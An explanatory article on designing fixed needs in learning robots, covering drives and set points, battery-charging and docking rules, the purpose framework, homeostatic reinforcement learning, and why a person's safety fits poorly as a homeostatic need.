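# Hardwired needs in robots: keeping themselves running and avoiding harm to people

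## Fixed needs, learned missions and drives

The designer of a robot that learns on the job can build in some objectives beforehand that later learning cannot change. Keeping the battery charged is the usual example of such a hardwired need, and not injuring people is the one with the highest stakes. The robot can learn the rest from its users and from experience, such as which cupboard the plates belong in or whether the household minds noise after ten. Roboticists took much of their vocabulary for this from the study of motivation in animals and people.

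Suppose a household robot has wheels, an arm and a camera. It reads its battery level as a number from 0 (flat) to 1 (full). It is in the kitchen with a person who is making tea and has asked it to tidy up.

A *purpose* is anything a designer or user wants a robot to do, learn or avoid, wherever it works. This robot's designer wants every unit of the model to keep itself running and hurt nobody, in any kitchen or garage, and has built both purposes into the robot as *needs*, which learning does not change. Tidying the kitchen is a *mission*, a purpose the robot acquires during its working life, usually (as here) because a user asks.

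The battery also has a *set point*, the value or range where the designer wants the charge to stay, say 0.3 and above. A *drive* is a number for how urgent a need or mission is right now. It is zero when things are where they should be and grows as they get further away. With the battery at 0.2, the simplest possible drive is the shortfall, 0.1; at 0.8 the drive is zero and the robot has no reason to visit the charger. For the mission, the drive could be the share of dishes still out of place, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. The drive for the person's safety is zero while the arm is well clear of her, but it has to rise before contact so that the robot can act before she is hurt. These drives have no common unit, and 0.7 for untidiness is not obviously more urgent than 0.1 for missing charge, so the designer also needs a rule for which comes first.

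### Why fix some purposes and leave others to learning

For a long time, robot designers knew the factory cell and the task, and they programmed the robot's behaviour directly. With reinforcement learning, a robot finds out by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The designer no longer writes the *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, but still chooses the place, the task and the reward. In open-ended learning, the designer doesn't choose these either. The robot sets its own goals and builds up skills before anyone has told it what they are for. This is useful for a robot that will work in thousands of different kitchens, but it makes it harder for the designer to ensure that the robot learns to do something useful.

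Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, argue that a designer who cannot know the places cannot define the robot's purpose in terms of places either. What the designer does know is the robot. So they define needs over a separate set of internal variables, which they call the motivational space, and leave the robot to discover what in each new place affects them. If $n_j$ is the point in that space where need $j$ is satisfied and $x_t$ is where the robot stands at time $t$, the drive is

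$$D_j = f_j(x_t - n_j)$$

and the designer chooses the function $f_j$. A linear one makes urgency grow in step with the shortfall; a quadratic one lets small shortfalls pass and large ones dominate. A goal is then any situation in a particular place that lowers a drive. Their example is a plug in a wall socket: nobody has to tell the robot about sockets, because once it finds that being plugged in lowers the battery drive, that situation becomes a goal in that room.

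In *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots*, Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2025) keep the same division in a control architecture that they tried on a real robot sorting fruit by weight. Drives do not depend on where the robot is, goals are the states that reduce the drives, and policies supply the actions that lead to those states. The robot can also build chains of goals. For example, it has to weigh a fruit to determine which basket the fruit belongs in, so weighing becomes a sub-goal.

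Keeping the battery charged should be a built-in need because, although a robot could in principle learn to do it, it would have to run out of power in the middle of the floor to discover that a flat battery is bad. Learning to avoid harming people in the same way could leave someone with a broken finger. However, the designer cannot build in everything the robot needs to know, having never seen the kitchen where it will work or learned where the owner keeps the colander.

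A robot with needs but no missions, steered by curiosity alone, might search a personal bag, break fragile things while handling them, or enter a forbidden room, according to *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024). It might also just waste its time. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) measured this milder problem using a simulated arm on a table with three coloured cubes and two boxes. One of the systems compared explored for novelty alone, which it estimated from how much a set of predictors disagreed about what would happen next. In the paper's own system, a user first stated a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects. A language model picked out the relevant cube, the arm started near it, and the robot earned two further rewards, one for keeping the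 gripper within 15 cm of the cube and one for lifting the cube at least 5 cm.

The arm with a purpose did better at reaching, pushing and placing the cube the user cared about. It also learned to pick that cube up and put it in a box, which the unfocused learners never began to learn, but it did somewhat worse with the other cube. Most conditions had only three training runs, all in simulation, but the result supports giving a self-directed learner a mission early, while it is deciding what to practise.

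### The purpose framework

Baldassarre and colleagues turned these ideas into a formal framework as part of the EU-funded project PILLAR-Robots. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists the project's intended fields as agri-food, "edutainment" and unstructured industrial and retail work.

The framework has three levels. At the top, people have purposes and particular scenes that would satisfy them. For a tidy kitchen, the scene might be plates in one cupboard and cups on a certain hook. At the middle level, the robot has needs and missions, which the paper calls "desires", and particular sensor readings that would satisfy them in its current surroundings. The lowest level is the domain, which consists of the actual surroundings, including people, and the robot's own body. The user and the robot perceive the kitchen through different senses, so the user's scene and the robot's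 target readings may correspond to different arrangements of plates. The mission matches the purpose when both correspond to the same arrangement.

A need starts from a need space $N$, whose points each sum up some aspect of the robot's situation, and a utility function $f$ that gives every point a number. The need itself is the set of points whose utility is not zero:

$$N^U = \{\, n \in N \mid f(n) \neq 0 \,\}$$

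For the household robot, $N$ could be the battery level, with a utility of 0 below 0.3 and 1 at 0.3 and above. The need is then the range from 0.3 to 1. Baldassarre and colleagues call this utility "primitive", meaning that the designer sets it directly and the robot does not derive it from any user's wishes.

Utility can also be negative, which gives *avoidance needs*. For example, the need space could be the force of the arm against a person, with utility −1 above some limit and 0 below it. By the definition, the need then consists of exactly the states in which the robot presses too hard on someone, and only the minus sign marks them as states to avoid. A programmer could overlook the sign and write code that turns every state in a need into a goal, which would make the robot try to press too hard on people. In the paper's worked scenario, the robot avoids this problem by storing only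 states with utility above zero as goals.

The battery in that scenario fits the definition less well. The robot receives energy utility only while it touches a charger, and the amount equals the missing charge, so it is 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 and zero when the battery is full. A full battery, presumably the goal, therefore does not count as meeting the need. The utility measures the relief that charging brings, much as Romero and colleagues defined utility in 2020, as the change in a drive when the robot reaches a state. Rewarding a full battery and rewarding relief can both work, but they encourage different behaviour. A robot that simply added up its relief would score higher the more energy it used and replaced.

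Missions get their utility second-hand. An alignment function, here $a$, links each point $m$ of the robot's mission space to a point in the user's purpose space, and the mission point inherits the utility that the user gives to that purpose point:

$$f_M(m) = f_P(a(m))$$

Suppose the user rates a kitchen with no dishes out at 1 and one with two dishes out at 0.6. The robot then assigns those ratings to its own counts of zero and two dishes. If its camera mistakes a vase for a dirty glass, the robot will miscount and apply a rating to the wrong kitchen.

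A mission covers only what the user specifies. In the same scenario, a user gives the robot the mission of visiting people in the daytime, worth 1 per visit. The robot still visits sleeping people at night because there is no penalty for doing so. The user then adds a purpose of avoiding night visits, with a value of −10, and a small bonus for charging at night. A robot that wakes someone and also charges scores −9 for the night.

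*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) uses language models to turn a spoken request into such functions. One model asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has the purpose right. Another splits the purpose into missions and gives each a weight; its instructions include a list of the needs the designer has already fixed. A third writes a drive function for each mission, which must return zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission. For a red apple that belongs on the right half of the table, it wrote $\max(0,\ 0.5 - x)$, where $x$ is the apple's position from left to right. The drive shrinks as the apple moves right and reaches zero at the midline.

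An expert then checked the functions by hand. Those for sorting cylinders by colour were mostly sound, but the system failed in 6 of 15 cases when the task was to stack cylinders by size. The paper attributes these failures to ambiguity that remained after the conversation with the user. The whole process worked on a robot with a simpler task, which was to put a cylinder in a box and press a button when the cylinder was out of reach. The robot usually finished in three or four iterations.

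Even the worked example with apples shows how hard it is to write a drive that is "zero when satisfied". Two of its four missions are to have an apple in the hand. Once both apples are in place, the gripper is empty, so those two drives are above zero again although the job is done. A hardwired need does not pass through this chain of models, which is a fair argument for hardwiring whatever must not go wrong, provided the designer wrote the function correctly.

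### Kinds of need

Baldassarre and colleagues sort needs by their purpose. *Homeostatic* needs are for keeping internal quantities near their set points. In their example, these are the battery level, the condition of the wheels and the condition of the gripper, each with its own sensor. *Social* needs are for a particular state of affairs involving people or other robots, such as keeping museum visitors engaged. *Epistemic* needs are for knowledge and skill. A robot might need a good set of fruit pictures to train its own recognition system, or need to improve the skills a mission requires. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that the classes overlap. For example, when the household robot asks the person where the colander goes, the need is both social and epistemic.

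Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues build in an "alignment need" whose drive pushes the robot to keep asking until it has a coherent version of what the user wants. This need is fixed, and its sole function is to acquire missions.

Homeostatic drives have the longest record in working robots. *Learning the Selection of Actions for an Autonomous Social Robot* (Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) describes a social robot that uses reinforcement learning to choose among a fixed set of skills to keep its needs within an acceptable range. Romero and colleagues list energy, maintenance, physical integrity and the task itself as operational needs, and add cognitive needs that make the robot explore. They also allow drives that never reach zero, which they call heterostatic. A drive for novelty might be one, since there is always something else to look at, whereas a battery drive falls to zero once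 the robot has charged.

The name of a need can be misleading about what its sensor measures. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, gave a two-armed Baxter robot a drive for assembling parts, a drive that only a supervisor's gesture of approval could satisfy, and an "energy" drive. The energy drive was based on an ambient light sensor, because the robot depended on its cameras and could not work well in the dark. Despite its name, such a drive stays at zero in a bright room, however little charge the robot has left.

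### Is a person's safety a homeostatic need?

Baldassarre and colleagues also place the physical integrity of the robot and the safety of the user under the homeostatic heading, as two kinds of survival. The history of the idea gives some reason to examine this pairing closely.

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within narrow limits as outside conditions change. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, built a theory of learning on a related idea in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his theory, a bodily need produces a drive, and an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the drive fell. The plug-and-socket example is similar, with a charger in place of food. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, applied the idea of homeostasis to machines.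 His homeostat of 1948 consisted of four linked electrical units. When a reading in one unit left its permitted range, a switch kept changing that unit's settings until the whole assembly settled. Ashby called the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive "essential variables".

In each of these cases, the body or machine regulates a quantity of its own. Battery charge fits this pattern, but a bruise on the person making tea does not, because it is a state of someone else's body.

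Under the formal definition, self-maintenance and avoiding harm to people can be grouped together. A need space summarises what the robot observes, and the robot observes people as well as its own battery, so force on a person's hand can be a dimension just as battery charge can. One could even treat the robot and the person as a single system, and an injury as a disturbance of it. On this view, the two needs are alike because the designer fixed both and wants both quantities kept within limits, but this similarity explains little about how either need works.

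A robot's battery drains on its own, so the need to recharge keeps returning and requires action. The need to avoid hurting people mostly requires restraint, since people do not get injured merely because the robot stands idle. Homeostatic control lets a quantity drift and then brings it back. This works for battery charge because the robot can recover from a low battery if it reaches the charger, but it is unacceptable for safety because it would mean injuring people slightly before correcting. The robot can also measure its own charge, if imperfectly, but it has to infer harm to a person from forces and camera images, and the person may move without warning.

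In their 2020 case for hardwired needs, Romero and colleagues defined needs in terms of the robot's internal states because the designer cannot know what will be around the robot. Taken strictly, this reasoning rules out other people's safety as a need, and their list of needs doesn't include it. The same researchers soon let a need depend on another person when they gave the Baxter robot an approval drive, though a supervisor's approval is much easier to detect than an injury about to happen.

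Avoiding harm to people fits better among the avoidance needs that Baldassarre and colleagues suggest for ethical purposes than alongside the robot's own integrity. Elsewhere in the paper, they class not hurting people with the safety and ethical requirements that a robot should satisfy in full while it cleans the house. Grouping a person's safety with the robot's integrity also hides the cases in which the two conflict. If the household robot starts to topple with a person beside it, the movement that protects its gripper may land its arm on her foot.

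## Keeping the battery charged

W. Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, was showing reporters two self-charging robots by the end of 1949. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Each had three wheels, a photocell, a touch switch under its shell and a two-valve amplifier. In the dark, a tortoise wandered in loops while its photocell swept the horizon. It drove towards a moderate light and turned away from a very bright one.

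Walter's tortoises needed almost no extra mechanism to recharge themselves. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* that the amplifier lost gain as the battery ran down, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise would stop repelling it when its battery was low. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. A tortoise with plenty of charge was supposed to turn away at the door. One with a low battery would drive in, and the charger would cut its motors until the battery had recovered to about 7 volts. The lamp would then repel the tortoise again, and it would leave. The battery's charge changed the behaviour directly, without the machine storing a set point or calculating a drive.

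This probably never worked from start to finish. Holland found no record of a fully successful cycle. A BBC newsreel presents Elsie as running home when her batteries fail, but she drives so straight that he thinks someone had almost certainly disabled her steering. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never got a charger. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a hobbyist's guide to the circuit, neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the change in behaviour when the battery runs low. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but she was built to approach lights, so they are weak evidence that her battery played a part.

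### From charge to drive

A modern robot usually has a number for its *state of charge*, the estimated share of the battery's energy that is left. The common method is to start from a known level, usually a full battery, and subtract the current that has flowed out since:

$$s_t = s_0 - \frac{1}{Q}\int_0^t I\,d\tau$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting level, $I$ the current and $Q$ the battery's capacity. The robot compares the calculated charge level with its set point, and the shortfall is the drive. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated robot this kind of drive, which it used to learn when and where to charge.

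A drive makes charging urgent but doesn't indicate where the charger is. The energy utility in Baldassarre and colleagues' worked scenario (0.7 at 0.3 charge) doesn't indicate this either, because the robot receives it only while touching a charger. A robot in the middle of the kitchen floor gets a signal of zero whether its charge is 5% or 95%. If contact is its only reward, it has no reason to set off and no way to tell whether it is getting closer. It also receives no penalty for running flat, apart from losing the utility it might have received later.

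The robot can also learn the wrong thing from early visits to a charger. On the first trial in the scenario, its battery is already full when it reaches a charger, and it gets no utility. As a result, it does not store the charger as a goal, even though it will need to know the location in two hours.

Baldassarre and colleagues suggest adding an *expected utility*, an estimate of the utility that will follow from each state. The robot can learn this estimate, and the designer can set some of its starting values. Suppose the robot discounts future utility by 1% for each second it has to wait. A charger a minute away, worth 0.7 on arrival, is then worth about 0.38 now, and this value rises as the robot gets closer, so the robot can tell which way to go. But under the same discount, a charger half an hour away is worth practically nothing, even though the robot has to leave earlier to reach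 it.

### When to leave

The designer can calculate the latest safe moment directly. If the robot draws power $P$, drives at speed $v$ and is a distance $d$ from the charger, it should leave when its remaining energy falls to

$$E_{\text{leave}} = k\,\frac{P\,d}{v} + E_{\text{reserve}}$$

where $k$ allows for detours. Say the household robot has a 100 Wh battery, draws 40 W and is tidying 30 m from its charger. At 0.5 m/s the trip takes a minute and uses 0.67 Wh. Doubling that for detours and keeping 5 Wh in reserve gives 6.3 Wh, so the robot can work down to about 6%. A safety filter can enforce the same limit on a learned policy.

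Many designers would send the robot to its charger at 20% battery. In this kitchen, that gives up about 20 minutes of work per charge. The loss matters if the person wants the dishes done before guests arrive, but it makes little difference over a week, because the unused energy stays in the battery and shortens the next charge. With an 80 W charger, the robot spends about 66% of its time working under either rule. The fixed threshold requires more trips, but each takes only two minutes of driving.

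The fixed threshold can strand the robot when the charger is far away. Suppose the same robot is working in the grounds of a large hotel, 1 km from its charger. The trip back takes 33 minutes and uses 22 Wh, so a robot that leaves at 20% charge runs out 100 m short. Under the calculated rule, it would have left at 49%.

Several robots in the previous section are built on the idea that a drive should not depend on where the robot is. The shortfall below a set point can be defined the same way in every building, but the time to leave for the charger depends on how far away it is. The robot therefore has to account for distance separately, either through a rule like this one or through what it has learned about the place.

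In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) used measured travel times to set a threshold for a small real robot. They simulated its battery readings so that a "flat" battery would not destroy the data. The robot had to warm itself under a red lamp and recharge under a blue one at the other end of an arena about two metres long. Three quarters of its crossings took 45 seconds or less, so the researchers set the threshold to allow 54 seconds.

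All six runs with this threshold failed within ten minutes. With the paper's own controller, four of six lasted until the camera stopped at 29 minutes. (The column headings in the table of results are the other way round, but the text makes sense only on this reading.)

The margin may have been too thin for repeated trips. The 45-second figure was defined so that one crossing in four took longer. If one in eight took longer than 54 seconds, the robot would have had about a 26% chance of getting through ten crossings. A household robot that recharges five times a day would still be stranded about twice a year if it failed on one trip in a thousand. The designer should therefore plan for the slowest trips, such as when someone has left a pushchair in the hall.

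### Going back and forth

A departure rule also needs a way to keep the robot heading for the charger once it has set off. Suppose the household robot checks the rule every second and works whenever the rule permits. Each metre it drives towards the charger uses 0.022 Wh but reduces the doubled allowance for the trip by 0.044 Wh, so after one metre it has enough energy to go back to work. It turns round, drives a metre, no longer has enough, and turns back towards the charger.

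A fixed threshold moves the same problem to the charger. The robot leaves the kitchen at 20%, arrives at 19.3% and charges for half a minute. It can leave once it is back at 20%, but it drops below 20% again as soon as it drives off. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering", and animal behaviour researchers call it "dithering".

The usual fix is *hysteresis*, using two thresholds instead of one. The robot starts charging at the lower threshold and continues until it reaches the upper one, say 90%. Walter's hutch used a rudimentary form of this: a tortoise would enter when its amplifier grew weak and had to stay until the battery reached 7 volts. The threshold controller that Stovold and colleagues used for comparison seems to have had only one level for charge. If so, the robot would have stopped seeking the charger as soon as its charge rose just above that level, and some of the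 advantage of their own controller may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

Their controller does have some built-in persistence. It simulates a flock of agents moving between two attractors, one for charge and one for temperature, whose pull varies with their readings. The robot acts on a need when enough of the flock has gathered at the corresponding attractor. Each agent heads for a point ahead of it and updates that point only every 25 time steps, so the flock turns slowly. A designer could get persistence more simply by adding a fixed bonus to whatever the robot is already doing, so that it switches only when another activity is clearly more urgent.

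*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) uses theories of how animals forage as the basis for its methods of making choices such as where to set the upper threshold. According to one of these theories, the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there drops to the average rate it could get over the whole cycle, including travel. Lithium batteries charge more slowly as they approach full, so a robot with a charger nearby should often leave before 100%, but it should stay longer if the trip is long.

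Wawerla also distinguishes self-sufficient robots from autonomous ones. A *self-sufficient* robot meets all its essential demands in a given environment over a long period. An *autonomous* robot does so without being under someone else's control. The Mars rovers collected their own solar energy but moved only when mission control told them to, so they were self-sufficient but not very autonomous. A household robot that somebody has to plug in every evening is neither, at least for energy.

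McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, treat the life of a self-sufficient robot as a repeating cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Opportunism means breaking that order when a good chance comes up. One simple rule from this line of research multiplies each deficit by a cue, a number for how available the remedy is. Suppose the kitchen is 0.7 untidy and the dishes within reach give a cue of 0.5, so tidying scores 0.35. If the robot is half charged and right next to the charger, with a cue of 0.9, charging scores 0.45. The robot then charges first, and a few minutes on the charger now may save it a trip later.

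The same rule can strand the robot. From the far end of the house, the charger's cue might be only 0.1, so charging would score just 0.1 even with a completely flat battery, and the robot would carry on with the dishes. Opportunistic charging can therefore usefully supplement a departure rule but can't replace it.

### When the charge estimate is wrong

All these rules depend on an estimate of the battery's charge, and counting current accumulates error. Suppose the 100 Wh battery runs at 20 V, and so holds 5 amp-hours, and the sensor always reads the current leaving the battery as 0.04 A too low. Over one discharge of 2 hours 20 minutes, the robot overestimates its charge by about 2 percentage points, which the reserve covers. Over 24 hours without a correction, the error reaches 19 points, and the estimate still shows plenty of charge when the robot is about to stop.

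The usual correction is to reset the count when the battery is full. A robot that only charges in short bursts may never reach full charge, so it should sometimes charge completely even if leaving earlier would be optimal under the marginal value theorem. Battery voltage is a second check, but it drops when the motors work hard. In some lithium batteries it also barely changes over most of the charge range, so a small error in measured voltage causes a large error in estimated charge.

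Ageing is worse, because the reserve does not help much. Suppose the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity and now holds 80 Wh, but the software still assumes 100 Wh. After the robot has used 80 Wh, the software estimates that 20% remains, but the battery is empty. The 6% rule therefore never triggers, and the 20% threshold triggers only when the robot has no charge left to get home.

The designer can have the robot remeasure its battery capacity periodically and treat a low voltage as an emergency, whatever the charge count is. It also helps to track the uncertainty in the charge estimate. If the charge could be 5 percentage points lower than estimated, the robot in the kitchen should leave at about 11% instead of 6%.

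### Finding the charger and docking

Most indoor robots find their way to the charger using a map and a stored position for the dock. The last half metre is harder, because the robot's contacts have to line up with the dock's. Robot vacuum cleaners often follow an infrared signal from the dock, while other robots use a camera and a printed marker. In the 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a machine that roamed the white corridors of their laboratory, looked for black wall outlets and plugged itself in. It had no computer, only transistor circuits, photocells and sonar. It relied on the contrast between the outlets and the walls, so its method would be hard to use in a typical home.

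A robot can touch a charger without charging, for example because the contacts are dirty or someone has switched off the socket. In the scenario of Baldassarre and colleagues, the robot would still receive its utility of 0.7, since the utility depends on contact and on how much charge is missing. It could sit on a dead charger until its battery ran out, and the utility would rise as the battery drained. Checking that current is flowing into the battery avoids this.

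If docking fails, the robot has to back off and try again. The 5 Wh reserve lasts seven and a half minutes at 40 W, enough for about seven one-minute attempts. After the second or third failed attempt, it would be more sensible to ask the person in the kitchen for help while the robot still has enough power to do so.

### Heat and wear

Baldassarre and colleagues list the battery, wheels and gripper under a robot's homeostatic needs, and motor temperature would be an obvious addition. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current. Holding a casserole that needs twice the torque of a saucepan, and so about twice the current, therefore produces about four times the heat, even if the arm doesn't move.

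Motor temperature, like battery charge, has a limit and changes while the robot works. The robot can let a motor cool by stopping or putting down its load, but if it is carrying a casserole to the table, it may have nowhere nearby to put it. It has to start looking for a place before the motor reaches its limit, much as it has to leave for the charger before the battery is empty.

Staying cool and staying charged can also conflict. In a second experiment, Stovold and colleagues put the charging station inside the hot area, so the robot had to overheat a little to recharge. With their first settings, no run lasted two and a half minutes, so they slowed both heating and charging. The flock controller then failed in 1 of 13 runs, and fixed thresholds failed in 6 of 13. This is decent evidence that a robot does badly if it treats each need separately, although the temperatures were simulated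 too. A designer could also have tried pairs of thresholds, or had the robot leave the charger early, cool down and come back.

Wear fits the pattern less well. A battery recharges and a motor cools while the robot rests, but a worn wheel stays worn, so the drive it triggers can only rise until somebody replaces the part. If the designer ranked that drive above the robot's missions, a slightly worn wheel could keep the robot in its dock for good. It would be better if the robot responded to wear by moving more gently and requesting a repair, and stopped only when the wheel was no longer safe.

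### Long deployments and battery swapping

Half-hour laboratory runs show little about how a robot would manage over months in a real building. STRANDS, a European project that placed mobile robots in care and security settings, reported 104 days of operation and 116 km of driving over four deployments. That is just over a kilometre a day, or less than 40 minutes of driving at the household robot's speed. The project measured how long a system ran before it failed beyond recovery or needed an expert to step in, and did not count help that on-site staff could easily give as the end of a run. A robot could therefore have a long uptime and still depend on someone to move a chair away from its dock. That standard is probably right for a care home, but it would not satisfy Wawerla's definition of self-sufficiency.

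A larger battery would mean fewer trips to the charger, but the robot has to carry it. Walter (1953) noted in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, a technical appendix to his book *The Living Brain*, that there is a best combination of battery capacity, chassis size and motor power. The trade-off is harsher for humanoids, because their legs have to hold up the battery even when the robot is standing still.

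Some makers have turned to battery swapping. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery in about three minutes, using a second pack for power during the swap. Boston Dynamics announced self-swapping for the version of its Atlas humanoid that it presented in January 2026. The Figure 03 robot, which the California company Figure presented in late 2025, instead charges wirelessly through coils in its feet at up to 2 kW. All of these details come from the companies themselves, and one demonstrated swap doesn't show how often swaps fail.

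If the household robot could swap its battery in three minutes instead of charging for 70, the share of time it spends working would rise from about 66% to 97%. However, the owner would have to buy a second battery and a rack to charge it in, and the robot would need to handle a heavy pack without dropping it.

A humanoid also has to keep enough energy in reserve to sit down, because if it loses power while standing, it may fall, possibly onto someone. A wheeled robot that runs out of power usually stops and blocks the hall.

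## Learning behaviour that serves fixed needs

Engineers usually write a robot's departure rule, charging thresholds and docking routine by hand. They could instead fix only the need and let the robot learn the behaviour that serves it. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the robot receives a reward whenever its internal quantities move towards their set points, and it uses a standard learning algorithm to learn what to do.

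The best-known version comes from neuroscience. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tried to explain how animals learn to keep themselves fed, watered and warm. Theories of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns to find food in a changing environment. Reinforcement learning theories explained how animals learn to get rewards, but simply assumed that food is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two using an updated form of Hull's idea that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces a drive.

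### Reward as a fall in drive

Their theory combines all the needs into one drive. If $h_i$ is the current value of an internal quantity and $h_i^*$ is its set point, then

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

When $n$ and $m$ are both 2, $D$ is the straight-line distance from the set points. Suppose the household robot is 0.6 short of charge and one of its motors is 0.2 too hot, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its drive is 0.632. If it charges until the shortfall is 0.2 while the motor stays hot, the drive falls to 0.283 and the robot earns a reward of about 0.35. Closing the last 0.2 earns only 0.083, less than half as much per unit of charge, because the hot motor now makes up more of the distance and charging reduces it less. If the motor were cool, closing the last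 0.2 would earn 0.2.

The exponents determine how the robot responds to deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ so that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If both exponents are 2 and only the battery is below its target, the drive equals the shortfall, so gaining 0.2 of charge gives a reward of 0.2 whether the robot is nearly flat or nearly full. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the shortfall. Reducing the shortfall from 0.6 to 0.4 then gives a reward of 0.20, while reducing it from 0.2 to zero gives 0.04.

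The squared version also makes the robot cautious. If the robot is 0.4 short on energy, a reliable charger that adds 0.2 gives it a reward of 0.12. A faulty charger that adds 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise supplies the same energy on average, but its average reward is 0.08. This bias is useful if a few failed visits could leave the robot stranded.

Because the formula uses the size of the deviation, an excess counts the same as an equal shortfall. That makes sense for body temperature, but a robot with a battery set point of 0.8 would lose reward by charging past it, and might waste energy to return to it. A designer can avoid this by counting only the shortfall.

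### Why these rewards favour stability

Unlike the energy utility that Baldassarre and colleagues used, Keramati and Gutkin's rule penalizes the robot for draining its battery. If the robot uses 0.4 of its charge and then recharges by the same amount, it loses 0.4 in reward and then gains 0.4 back.

This removes the incentive to waste energy but gives the robot no reason to hurry. A robot that is 0.6 short earns 0.6 whether it charges at once or waits ten minutes first. Discounting gives it a reason to act soon by multiplying a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per minute and charging takes a single step, the reward for charging at once is still worth 0.6, but waiting ten minutes first reduces it to 0.543.

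Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result by writing out the sum of discounted rewards. Every drive value after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step with a minus sign and once at the start of the next step with a plus sign and slightly more discounting. What remains is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The robot can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted drive. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the second term disappears for any path that ends at the set point. The total reward then depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so a policy that nearly destroys the robot on the way scores as well as one that takes the shortest route.

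The original theory assumes that internal quantities stay constant when the agent does nothing, so an agent would need to reach its set point only once. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* and extend the theory to quantities that drift all the time, as battery charge does. They also discount by elapsed time, whereas the earlier version discounted by the number of actions, so a one-second turn and an hour on the charger could count equally. The equivalence between reward and stability still holds.

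Even so, the result doesn't guarantee that the robot will do useful work. A robot that only has to keep its battery charged and its motors at a safe temperature can do both by sitting on its charger forever. It will tidy the kitchen only if that mission also contributes to its reward, and the designer then has to decide how much.

A more serious problem is that the robot minimises total drive over time, so it may allow a large deviation for a short time. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, in which a temporary rise in body temperature can help fight an infection and so reduce the total deviation. The robot in Stovold and colleagues' second experiment had to make the same kind of trade-off when it overheated a little to reach its charger.

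This kind of trade is unacceptable when a person's safety is at stake. Suppose the household robot is 0.1 short of charge and the person making tea is standing between it and the charger. If it waits ten seconds for her to move, its drive of 0.1 adds up to 1.0. If it shoves past her in one second, pressing 0.3 over the force limit, its drive for that second is 0.32. Shoving her therefore produces the lower total drive. Giving more weight to force would make this rarer, but a long enough delay would still favour a shove.

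### What the policy has to sense

The right action depends on the robot's internal state as well as on what its camera shows. From the camera image alone, a policy can't distinguish a kitchen seen with a full battery from the same kitchen seen with an empty one. Suppose half an hour on the charger gives a reward of 0.3 when the battery is low and nothing when it is full, and the lost work subtracts 0.1 either way. If the two cases are equally common, docking gives an average net reward of 0.05, so a policy that can't sense the charge level learns to dock every time. If the charge level is an input, the policy can learn to dock only when the battery is low.

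For this reason, Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn over combinations of internal and external states. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* tests whether sensing the internal state matters, using an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards, which regulate their temperature by moving between warmer and cooler places. The agent also had needs for energy, water, security and mating. It managed its needs more efficiently, fairly and stably than a control agent that could not sense its internal state.

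The clearest uses on real machines concern motor temperature, which the previous section suggested adding to the list of needs. Legged robots repeatedly put heavy loads on their motors, and an overheated motor may shut down mid-job. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a walking policy the motor temperatures as inputs and rewarded it for keeping them within limits. They tested it on a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. In a separate experiment on the same model, an extra policy adjusted the robot's ordinary gait according to motor temperature. The robot walked for over 13 minutes while carrying 3 kg, whereas the ordinary gait alone overheated the motors in about 5. Disney's engineers used the same method in their walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, whose small neck motors have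 to hold up a large head inside a costume.

In each of these cases, the engineers chose the limit and supplied the sensor readings, and the policy learned which movements kept the motors cooler. This works well for motor temperature because the engineers know the limit from the motor's specification but would find it hard to write a cooler way of walking by hand.

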